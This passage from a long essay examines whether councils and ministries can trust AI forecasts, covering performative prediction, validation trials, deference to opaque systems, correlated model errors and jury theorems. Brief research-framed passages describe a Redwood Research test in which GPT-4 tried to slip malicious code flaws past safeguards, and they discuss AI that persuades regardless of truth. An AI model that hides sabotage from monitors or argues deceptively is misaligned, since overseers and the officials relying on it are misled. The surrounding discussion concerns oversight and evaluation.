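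The condition about jumps fails quite easily. Suppose a school sends a worker to every family whose child it expects to miss more than 10% of days, and that a certain group of pupils would miss 14% without a visit and 8% with one. Any forecast above 10% triggers visits that bring absence down to 8%, while forecasts of 10% or less leave it at 14%, so no single forecast is accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Here, the school could forecast exactly 10% for a random third of the pupils and slightly over 10% for the rest. The pupils would then miss (14 + 8 + 8) ÷ 3 = 10% of days on average, as forecast, although the forecast would be wrong for every one of them. These useless forecasts would look better on the school's record than a forecast of 14% for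 everyone, even though the 14% forecast would get every family a visit.

Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Most forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a public forecast changes behaviour only when it becomes common knowledge, so that people know that others are also acting on it. Hardly anyone acts on the forecasts of a bot in a Metaculus tournament, but many people would act on those of a government's official adviser. This makes the argument from track record partly self-defeating, because if a good record persuades people to act on a model's forecasts, the model is no longer working under the conditions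 in which it earned that record.

Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, as saying that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. On this view, prediction is a form of power. In the bank example, an owner of the newspaper who had bet on the bank's collapse could have the AI publish 90%, make money and still keep a good record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses the related idea of "performative power", roughly a firm's ability to change what people do through its predictions. Véliz is right that a record of accurate predictions about people can't by itself show whether the predictor foresaw what they did or influenced it. But her remark goes too far as a general account of forecasting, since weather forecasts can be accurate without anyone controlling the weather.

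### Is society predictable at all?

Some sociologists would expect this. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that society can't have laws in the strong sense that nature does. People can learn of any regularity that scientists find in their behaviour and then undo it, whereas in a physical system "the components do not read the papers written about them." They add that nations, markets and religions consist largely of shared beliefs, and cease to exist when people stop believing in them. As further evidence, they note that two centuries after Auguste Comte, social physics has produced nothing like a periodic table.

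They doubt that simulated people will make the project succeed. A language model has been trained on most of social science, so when it simulates a famous experiment it may simply reproduce the published result, a problem they call theory leakage. But they accept that models of epidemics help to explain how behaviour spreads, and that simulated agents that can argue about norms might capture some of the reactions that older models left out.

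Carl Shulman replies that some people already do better than others on social questions. He told 80,000 Hours that the people who understood COVID-19 vaccines most deeply more often saw that development could go much faster than before. The example is weaker support for his point than it could be, because much of what those people understood was biology and trial procedure, and viruses, unlike people, don't change their behavior in response to published research.

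The two sides are partly talking about different things. A council needs a figure for one city that will hold for a few years, not a universal law of truancy. People's ability to undo a regularity matters little if they don't do so in that time. Grunberg and Modigliani also showed that reacting to a forecast doesn't always make it wrong. So the sociologists' argument doesn't rule out good advice on home visits. It has far more force against a forecast of how a constitution will work after fifty years, because several generations will have had time to reinterpret it. Differences in skill on questions that resolve within a few months can't show whether anyone can make such a long-range forecast well.

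### The strongest test available

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman discusses several ways to test an adviser on hard questions. The most ambitious is to train a system only on data up to some past date and see what it can predict. For example, a system trained on everything known in 1900 could be tested on whether it forecasts quantum mechanics or modern AI. He acknowledges that the world economy can't supply many nearly independent tests, as the outcomes of a million workers next year can. He also notes that developers who adjust a model until it gets the 2008 recession right have given it hints about unemployment and health in the years that followed. Zhang and Stadie add that a model with training data old enough to exclude the events being predicted may be too outdated to stand in for the one people want to use.

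Shulman's other main idea is to test methods of reasoning as well as answers. Researchers would pick a small set of simple rules, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the conclusion would be the same if the political parties swapped places. They would see which rules lead AI systems to right answers on questions with known answers, then have the systems follow those rules on other questions. The set has to be small so that nobody can build the answers they want into it. To show that a rule can make a big difference, Shulman points to scientific publishing. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, but findings hold up much better when journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results.

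Researchers could then train an AI to lie while obeying the rules, and check whether any lies get through. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a similar test in which GPT-4 tried to hide malicious flaws in computer programs. The group's safeguards helped but didn't catch every flaw. Programs are also relatively easy to check, because a tester can run them.

Shulman also wants rivals to check each other. Computer scientists on the left and the right would each train their own model to predict accurately, examine its internal workings to find out what it represents as true, and compare the answers. Agreement would be reassuring, as it is when geologists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. But the models would have learned from much the same text, so they could share its mistakes. He would add independent watchdogs that probe the big companies' models for dishonesty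 and bias, and he warns against taking a model's advice on how to regulate the company that made it.

A government could combine these ideas with a real trial. Suppose a pensions ministry wants to know how far it can trust a model. It could do the following:

1. **Write down the claim.** "The model understands pensions" is too vague to fail. "The model can predict, to within 2 percentage points, how many more people will be in work at 65 if the pension age rises by a year" is not.
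2. **Register the forecasts before the event.** The ministry deposits them with the national statistics office, along with the exact version of the model and a range for each figure. Most stay sealed, so that they can't affect the outcome. The office publishes a few, chosen by lottery, to find out how much publication changes what people do.
3. **Introduce the change in stages.** A lottery decides which regions go first, and the others serve as the comparison. Where the law forbids that, the ministry can compare people born just before and just after the date from which the new pension age applies.
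4. **Give rivals the same questions.** These should include models from competing developers, pension economists, and the simple forecast that nothing will change, which the trained models in the Swedish vaccination trial failed to beat.
5. **Ask about the developer's own interests.** The ministry could have the model forecast the effects of a tax on data centres and of similar taxes on other industries, then check whether its errors favour the company that built it.
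6. **State the range of the result.** The ministry names the population, size of change, period and measure that the test covers, and claims nothing beyond them.

The sealed forecasts address the problem of the struggling town. If the agency had published its forecast of 12.5% in some similar towns and sealed it in others, about 12.5% of residents would have left the first group of towns and about 5% the second, assuming that people in the second group had no other forecast to react to. The difference would have shown that the accurate forecast helped cause the departures.

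The test needs a fair number of separate cases. Suppose the model gives ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time but contain it only 60% of the time. In a test with five regions, four or more of the ranges would contain the result about a third of the time. With twenty regions, sixteen or more would do so only about 5% of the time. Even twenty regions may amount to fewer than twenty separate tests, since one recession would affect them all.

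If a model passed, ministers would have some reason to trust its predictions of how people respond to a one-year rise in the pension age over the next few years. This would be useful because a pension reform contains many smaller questions like it, and errors on those can cost billions. The forecast of poverty in 2065 would still be outside the stated range, so ministers would need some other reason to believe it.

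## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI whose reasoning cannot be checked?

People believe doctors and engineers without following their reasoning, and the pensions ministry might hope to believe a model in the same way, though its officials couldn't retrace the steps that led to the forecast. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines opacity as the inability to follow a process from a known input to a desirable output in time for the person who has to decide. By this definition, an analysis that a statistician could check in six months is still opaque to councillors who have to vote this week.

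### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think those reasons are good. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers much the same list as a set of questions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people now face Goldman's problem when they choose between AI systems. They would face it, for example, if one model predicted that home visits would reduce truancy and another predicted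 that they wouldn't.

The councillors could start with the arguments. They can check whether a trial that a model cites exists, but probably not whether it used the right statistical method. Goldman thinks that if one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. He is much more cautious about quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also give them. Such answers are almost no evidence that a language model is right, because it writes fluent prose in seconds whether it is right or wrong. The councillors would learn more by having each model answer the other's objections.

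Agreement among advisers is harder to use than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong. In general, if one adviser already accepts a claim, a second adviser's agreement is further evidence only if

P(second agrees | first accepts the claim and it is true) > P(second agrees | first accepts the claim and it is false).

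Suppose the first model's answer makes it 90% likely that the visits work, or odds of 9 to 1. If an equally good and fully independent model agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If instead the second model was trained on much the same text, it might agree with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement would then multiply the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, raising the probability from 90% to 91%. Few councillors would know whether the two models were independent.

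Credentials show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. Models can pass many of the same exams, but a person who passes a medical exam has usually learned a good deal that the exam didn't cover, and a model may not have. The model may also change after the exam. Crockett complains that the outputs of companies' models vary unpredictably as engineers adjust them behind the scenes. In Goldman's view, a novice can infer that people trained by a proven expert are probably good too, and a similar inference seems to apply to a new version of a proven model. The inference is riskier for models, though, because a more capable model can still do worse at a particular task, as the frontier models did when they were used to simulate people.

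Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, and the novice has nothing else to go on, it makes sense to trust the other. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A councillor can easily find out which company built a model, but that won't help in choosing between two models if both companies would profit from the same answer.

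Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can judge them because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can also see whether a machine works again after a repair, and the council's trial lets them check in much the same way whether home visits work. Goldman admits that jurors cannot collect the track records of the expert witnesses in a case. A track record is easier to collect for an AI, because a council could put hundreds of test questions to a model in an afternoon, more than an economist would agree to answer. That record helps only with questions similar enough to those in the test.

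*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers* describes the circular reasoning that can result from testing an AI without independent access to the truth. To know that software for screening out misinformation is reliable, its designers must know that the claims it removed were misleading, but to know that, they must know that the software is reliable. Attendance figures avoid this problem for forecasts about home visits, because they are recorded whether or not anyone believed the forecast, but no comparable data would settle whether a constitution had been a good idea.

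### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

If the officials find a model that does well on these tests, they still have to decide what to do with their own opinions. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons on a question rather than be weighed alongside them. This is called preemption, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the theory to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

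The usual argument for preemption is that it improves accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an official on 60%, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer. On 100 questions, both will be right on about 54, only the AI on 36, only the official on 6, and neither on 4. An official who always follows the AI gets 90 right. One who overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, loses 18 right answers and gains 3, for a total of 75.

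This is a good argument against overruling the AI, but an official can take account of both opinions without doing that. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 86%.

When the two opinions agree, the AI has about a 93% chance of being right. An official who weighs both opinions therefore gives the same answers as one who always follows the AI, but has a more accurate idea of how likely each answer is to be wrong.

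That can change a decision. Suppose the home visits would gain the council £100,000 if they work and lose it £700,000 if they don't. With a 90% chance of working, they would gain the council £20,000 on average, so it should go ahead. With an 86% chance, they would lose it £12,000 on average. The more a mistake would cost, the more such differences matter. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) makes a related argument about medicine, that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases.

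The 86% figure applies only if the official's opinion reflects some information that the AI's answer lacks. If the official has only skimmed a report that the model had already taken into account, the disagreement may not be evidence against the AI's answer, and the figure should stay at about 90%. Supporters of preemption have a point that officials who lowered the figure for every doubt of their own would often count the same evidence twice. But the official may know something decisive that nobody told the model, such as that all the city's outreach workers resigned last week. If knowledge like that makes the official right 95% of the time, the chance that the AI is right falls to about 32%.

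Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends the weighing view, which philosophers call the total-evidence view. He accepts that some AI systems are authorities, in the sense that they are much better placed than the user to answer questions in some field. (On that definition, a system could be an authority for a councillor but not for an economist.) He thinks that three old objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI:

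- An authority may not have considered everything that the novice knows. Users of an AI that is nearly always right may assume that it has.
- People can become stuck with a bad authority. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but Lange thinks that AI systems give few such warnings.
- Users who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis has stopped reasoning about the patient without learning how the system reached its answer.

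The second objection is weaker than it was, because the models in Vivalt's test tended to give wider ranges where their forecasts were worse. A wide range can therefore be a useful warning, if someone asks for it. The third objection also applies less to language models that write out their reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Lange proposes that users should defer to an AI by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions: the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, there are signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. This rule is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since an official who follows it will usually just accept the AI's answer. Unlike under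 preemption, however, the official has to keep thinking about the question to notice when one of the conditions applies. The last condition is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes an answer can usually think of something the AI might have missed.

Public bodies will probably meet the first condition most often. Suppose the AI was right 90% of the time on questions about school attendance, and the official now asks it about pensions. Its skill may carry over, or it may do no better on pensions than a coin toss. The official is still right 60% of the time and still disagrees with it.

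| Chance that the 90% carries over | AI's expected accuracy | Chance that the AI is right in this disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 86% |
| 75% | 80% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 61% |
| 25% | 60% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 40% |

If the official thinks the AI's record has a 50% chance of carrying over to the new question, the AI's answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If that chance is below 25%, the official should rely on their own judgement, even though the AI has by far the better record. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system's average accuracy is little help in deciding whether to defer to it. An official with a new kind of question mostly needs to know how similar it is to the questions the AI's record is based on.

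Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify for deference. A system has to show sustained accuracy in its field, and its users need ways to keep checking its reliability and to notice when one of the four conditions arises. He thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close, when they have gone through rigorous clinical testing and doctors can question odd results. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote, but people still need to test even a more capable model on the kind of question at hand, and to keep testing it.

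### Like an expert or like an instrument?

If an AI is an instrument like a thermometer, which people use without asking for reasons, its opacity may not matter much. If it is more like an expert, people may be able to trust it as they trust experts. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) criticizes the common argument that laypeople may trust human experts and AI systems in the same blind way because both are "black boxes". In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she objected to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

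Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that she has misread the purpose of the comparison, which only has to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They regard AI as a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede argued in 2022 that AI has features of both, but that what justifies relying on instruments or experts can't justify relying on AI.

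The instrument side has some historical support. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls a point the philosopher Paul Humphreys made about thirty years ago. Physicists were already using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer from large numbers of random trials, even when nobody could follow their inner workings. Inscrutability was therefore not a sufficient reason to reject neural networks, the kind of system language models are built on.

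The strongest objection to treating an AI as a trusted colleague concerns accountability. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that scientists can depend on work they don't understand because they trust the people who did it, and that only agents who can answer for their actions can have this kind of trust in each other. An AI application isn't such an agent, so scientists who depend on one lack the usual justification. *Of Opaque Oracles* answers with the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to this paper, scientists need good evidence that AlphaFold2 is reliable for the task, and competent researchers whom they can trust to have tested it, but they don't need to trust AlphaFold2 itself. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise defends the view that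 people can appropriately trust an AI nobody can explain if past experience gives them a sound basis for doing so.

The reply works well for proteins, because laboratories can measure their shapes and compare them with the predictions. There are fewer measurements for home visits and none for a new constitution. A council that relies on an AI in this way is also trusting the people who tested it, so it should find out who they are and what they tested.

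Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities* that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it that counts as an expert. On this view, the council should trust its education analyst, working with the model, more than the model itself. That is sensible advice if the analyst knows when to doubt the model, so Lange's four conditions still matter.

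The council can use what is right in each comparison without settling the dispute. Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human witness where the similarities are relevant, without claiming that it is one. Putting Goldman's five questions to a model is one way to do this. But a thermometer whose scale stops at 50 degrees gives no reading at 80, while a language model will answer a question about pensions as readily as one about truancy, so its users have to keep track of where the tested range ends.

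### Arguments that persuade whether or not they are true

A councillor who doubts the model's figure can ask it to explain, but *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that the explanation may soon be very weak evidence. The author expects AI to become far more persuasive than any person within our lifetimes, and thinks problems in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. People who know this would have less reason to believe anything on the strength of an argument, because sounding convincing would be a poor sign that its conclusion is true.

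Suppose a councillor is undecided about home visits. A human adviser can make a convincing case for a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so a convincing case should raise the councillor's confidence in the claim from 50% to 67%. If an AI can do so 95% of the time for true claims and 90% of the time for false ones, its convincing case should raise that confidence only to 51%. Councillors can roughly check whether an AI could persuade them either way by asking it to argue the opposite and seeing whether that convinces them too. The paper also warns about motivated reasoning, which is a risk here because a councillor who already wants the visits can get a persuasive case for them within a minute.

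Listeners can check an argument instead of relying on how convincing it feels. They can look up the trial it cites, redo the subtraction or ask a rival model to look for mistakes. Such checks give them what Goldman calls direct justification, which doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty. When a council can't check a claim, it can ignore the explanation and go by the model's record. A model that is right 90% of the time on similar questions deserves about the same confidence however eloquent its explanation is.

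### Having an answer and understanding it

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that researchers who trust AI to overcome their own limitations may believe they understand more about the world than they do. An interview with them in Scientific American, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, mentions evidence that using a search engine can make people think they know things they can merely look up, and that students who answer test questions with an AI assistant overestimate how well they understand the topic. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which people mistake the questions AI can answer for all the questions there are. A council could make this mistake by comparing five school attendance schemes on days missed and never asking why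 some children are frightened of school.

People can defer to an AI without understanding its reasoning, just as they can cross a bridge without understanding its engineering. The danger comes when officials wrongly think they understand why a program works and change it on that basis. For example, they might replace home visits with phone calls that leave out whatever made the visits work. Officials can test their understanding by explaining to a colleague, without consulting the model, what would happen if they made that change.

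One person can also pass the mistake on to a whole council. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes Virginia Leavell's finding that experts who over-amplify AI outputs risk creating illusions of certainty. An analyst would do this by telling the councillors "4 points" without giving the range from 1 to 7.

### Who profits from the advice

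Lange sees AI systems' freedom from social and economic pressures as an advantage, but the companies that build them face those pressures. Crockett notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data for its GPT models, and that engineers adjust such models to suit corporate goals. She also worries about the researchers who might check them, since industry funding encourages scientists to ask questions that are friendly to technology companies. A developer could profit from a council's decision, for example if its model recommended a truancy scheme that needed a lot of software.

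This is a much stronger reason for care when a question involves the developer's business. An AI company seems to have little to gain from exaggerating the effect of breakfast clubs, for example. Crockett recommends open models with transparent documentation, which would at least let a public body keep using the version it tested. An open model can still be biased, so the council would also need to look for errors that consistently favour the developer.

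Defenders of AI can fairly answer that all this applies to people as well. The study that found 5% of company-sponsored reports unfavourable, compared with 38% of the others, was about human researchers. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* suggests that people often, if not mostly, don't know which experts are biased or have interests that differ from their own. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Human experts can be opaque too. An experienced doctor may be unable to explain how she could tell that a patient was seriously ill. A council that refuses to defer to an AI for these reasons will usually defer instead to a consultant with the same faults.

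A human adviser still has some advantages over an AI. A council can cross-examine a consultant, ask who else is paying her, and sue her for negligence. It can test a model far more thoroughly than it could test her, but only on questions whose answers are already known. Neither the pension economist nor the model has a personal record of forecasting as far ahead as poverty in 2065. The economist's profession does have a long-range record, because government actuaries were already publishing such projections in the 1980s, and anyone can now compare them with what happened. If those projections turned out well, Goldman's point about trainees gives the ministry some reason to listen to the people who learned from those actuaries. The ministry can't make the same check for language models, because they have no predecessors that were making forecasts in the 1980s.

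## Would one AI judge better than many people deciding together?

A model could beat both the economist and the average councillor and still do worse than the council. A working council has staff who collect figures, parents who object at public meetings, members who argue before they vote, and elections that can bring in people who reverse the decision. Anyone who wants a model to decide instead has to compare it with that whole arrangement, not with one member. The forecasting tournaments partly make this comparison, since the best systems tied with teams of professionals, but those teams were small and hand-picked.

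### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be far more reliable than any single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version, in which people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows.

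Suppose the council asks an assembly of 101 residents whether home visits will pay for themselves, and each resident has a 55% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = sum from k = 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.84,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k residents out of 101. On average 55 or 56 residents vote correctly. That number typically varies by about five either way, so it usually stays above 50. Residents who are individually little better than a coin toss therefore get 84% of such questions right together. But if each had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 16% of the time.

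Now suppose that every resident asks the same language model, which is right 75% of the time, and votes as it advises. Each resident's accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 75%, because the residents are now all right or all wrong together.

The fall begins well before everyone follows the model. In the table, each resident follows it with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgement.

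| Chance that a resident follows the model | Each resident's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 84% |
| 5% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% | 57% | 84% |
| 20% | 59% | 78% |
| 30% | 61% | 75% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% |

Decisions improve when a few residents follow the AI, because their better-informed votes tip some close results the right way. By 30%, however, the followers form a bloc large enough to decide almost every question, regardless of how the other residents vote.

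In a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann show that as a group grows, its majority still approaches certainty of being right only if each voter's chance of following an opinion leader is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter deciding alone is right. For p = 0.55, that limit is about 9%. In an electorate of a million, the majority would be almost certain to be right if each voter had an 8% chance of following the model, but only 75% likely to be right, the same as the model, if that chance were 10%.

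### When the model still wins

A model that is right 95% of the time easily beats the assembly. If residents judge independently and are each right 55% of the time, the assembly would need about 270 of them to match the model.

The model can also be the better judge at much lower accuracy, because real voters are seldom independent. They read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses, so bad evidence misleads many of them at once. Suppose the residents all read the same report on home visits. Such reports point to the right answer on 70% of questions, and on those each resident is right 70% of the time. On the other 30%, the reports mislead, and each resident is right only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 55%, but the majority is now right on almost all the questions where the reports are sound and almost none where they mislead, or about 70% overall. Adding a million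 residents wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry concludes that a group "cannot beat the facts" it shares, so the model, which is right 75% of the time, is the better judge here.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people's errors correlate. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a rough conversion: n voters whose votes have a correlation of γ are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. According to Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, human forecasters' errors typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.1, the 101 residents are worth about nine independent voters, and nine such voters reach the right answer about 62% of the time. The 84% is therefore close to a best case, and people who cite Condorcet against AI need to show that their voters are anything like independent.

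### Asking several models instead of one

A council that consults many models may gain little over consulting one, because the models tend to make similar errors. Spiro tested three from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 past forecasting questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same conversion, any number of models with errors this correlated would be worth at most about 1.3 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a single model contributed as much as 1.4 independent forecasters.

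Newer models forecast much better than Spiro's old ones, but their errors may still not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

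Panels of models can still help somewhat. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers models that are each right 80% of the time, using error correlations measured between open models from different families. Even an infinitely large panel would be wrong on between about 4% and 18% of questions, compared with 20% for a single model. An error rate near 4% would be a big improvement, but a council would have to measure the correlation on its own kind of question to know which end of the range it was near.

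Shared errors do more damage when many institutions rely on the same few models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, but an applicant whom the models misjudged had few other places to go. Likewise, if a hundred councils decide separately about home visits, those that get it wrong can learn from those that get it right, but if they all follow one model, there may be none that got it right.

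It's less clear how far people have begun to share the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would produce, but the general movement towards the right answer could explain the whole shift. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably much less inclined to copy a chatbot than most people.

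An institution can protect its members' independence by having them judge before they see the model's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on topics such as skin cancer and faked videos. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's answer as advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting wrong answers, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

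The method depends on people who can do the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified only 51.1% of the time. None of the datasets involved choosing a public policy. Still, council members could easily write down a provisional vote before opening the model's report.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A second argument for the crowd is about people who solve a problem together, whereas Condorcet's voters only vote. It comes from a computer simulation that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They placed 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gave each a random value. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver at point 100 with steps of 12, 4 and 13 first checks point 112 and moves there if its value is higher. Otherwise it tries 104, then 113, and it stops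 when none of its steps leads to a higher value. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that in a group, another solver takes over whenever one gets stuck.

There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. Hong and Page found that ten chosen at random did better together than the ten that scored best alone. The best solvers tend to be alike. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, her top ten included solvers with steps 10-6-17, 17-10-6 and 6-10-17. All three solvers stop at any point where none of those three steps leads higher, so the second and third can't move the group past a point where the first is stuck.

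The political theorist Hélène Landemore applies this idea to democracy. She argues that a large and varied group of citizens deliberating together can outperform individual experts, however capable, because its members approach a problem in different ways. Five education economists studying truancy might all overlook something that a bus driver, a school nurse or someone who used to skip school might notice in an assembly.

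Hong and Page also presented a theorem, summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Thompson argued that the theorem, once corrected, adds little to its own assumptions. Her example uses six kinds of solver. Each sometimes gets stuck, but at every point short of the best solution at least one can make progress. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. The best fifty out of 10,000 random solvers, however, will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind. The theorem assumes that fifty copies do no better than one, so the random group wins. Thompson points out that employers do not choose staff from large pools of identical candidates.

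She also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's result. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random group. This is a serious objection to treating the result as a mathematical proof of democracy. But the simulation did replicate, and it is still a good illustration of why a group of similar experts can get stuck. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier evidence that diversity tends to matter more than ability when people estimate quantities, and less when they work on hard technical or mathematical problems. Truancy policy involves both kinds of task.

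The theorem's use of clones is odd for people but realistic for AI, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of three small models discuss tasks such as counting disks in a jar and judging research papers. Groups that mixed models from three companies became more accurate by deliberating, while groups of clones did not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of identical AI judges were right about half the time, whether they had three members or seven, while varied panels were right about 63% of the time. On the panels of identical judges, a lone dissenter was more likely to switch when right than when wrong. This resembles the imitation that Gao and Xiao saw among their research agents. Stronger models may debate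 better, but a council shouldn't assume that a thousand copies of one model offer the benefits of many different people deliberating.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Landemore's argument assumes people who differ within a shared kind of cognition, and that nobody has settled whether it extends to a mind very unlike a human one. In Hong and Page's model, the best group includes both people and an AI if the AI gets stuck in different places from the people, but an AI that never gets stuck doesn't need the group. Thompson observes that a program could check all 2,000 points and pick the highest, which no team could beat. But that program can look up the value of every solution, and no council has a list of every possible truancy policy with its true value.

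### Knowledge that nobody has collected

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a critique of central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could ever compile such a list. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week, and people often act on it without being able to put it into words. Statistics leave this knowledge out, but prices let others benefit from it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less, though most never learn why it became scarce.

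People who deal with truancy up close have plenty of this kind of knowledge. A caretaker knows which gate the bullies wait at, and a teacher can tell from a boy's face on Monday that he won't be in on Tuesday. None of it appears in the figures that a council officer gives to a model.

AI weakens a good part of Hayek's argument. Planners in 1945 had to work from totals, because no office could read a whole country's letters. A model could read every school's notes each night and talk to every parent in the parent's own language, and Hall's proposed AI delegates would pass on what each citizen wants. Such a system could keep up with local changes, and might infer some of what people can't express from what they do. (Whether parents would want a system that knew this much about them is another matter.)

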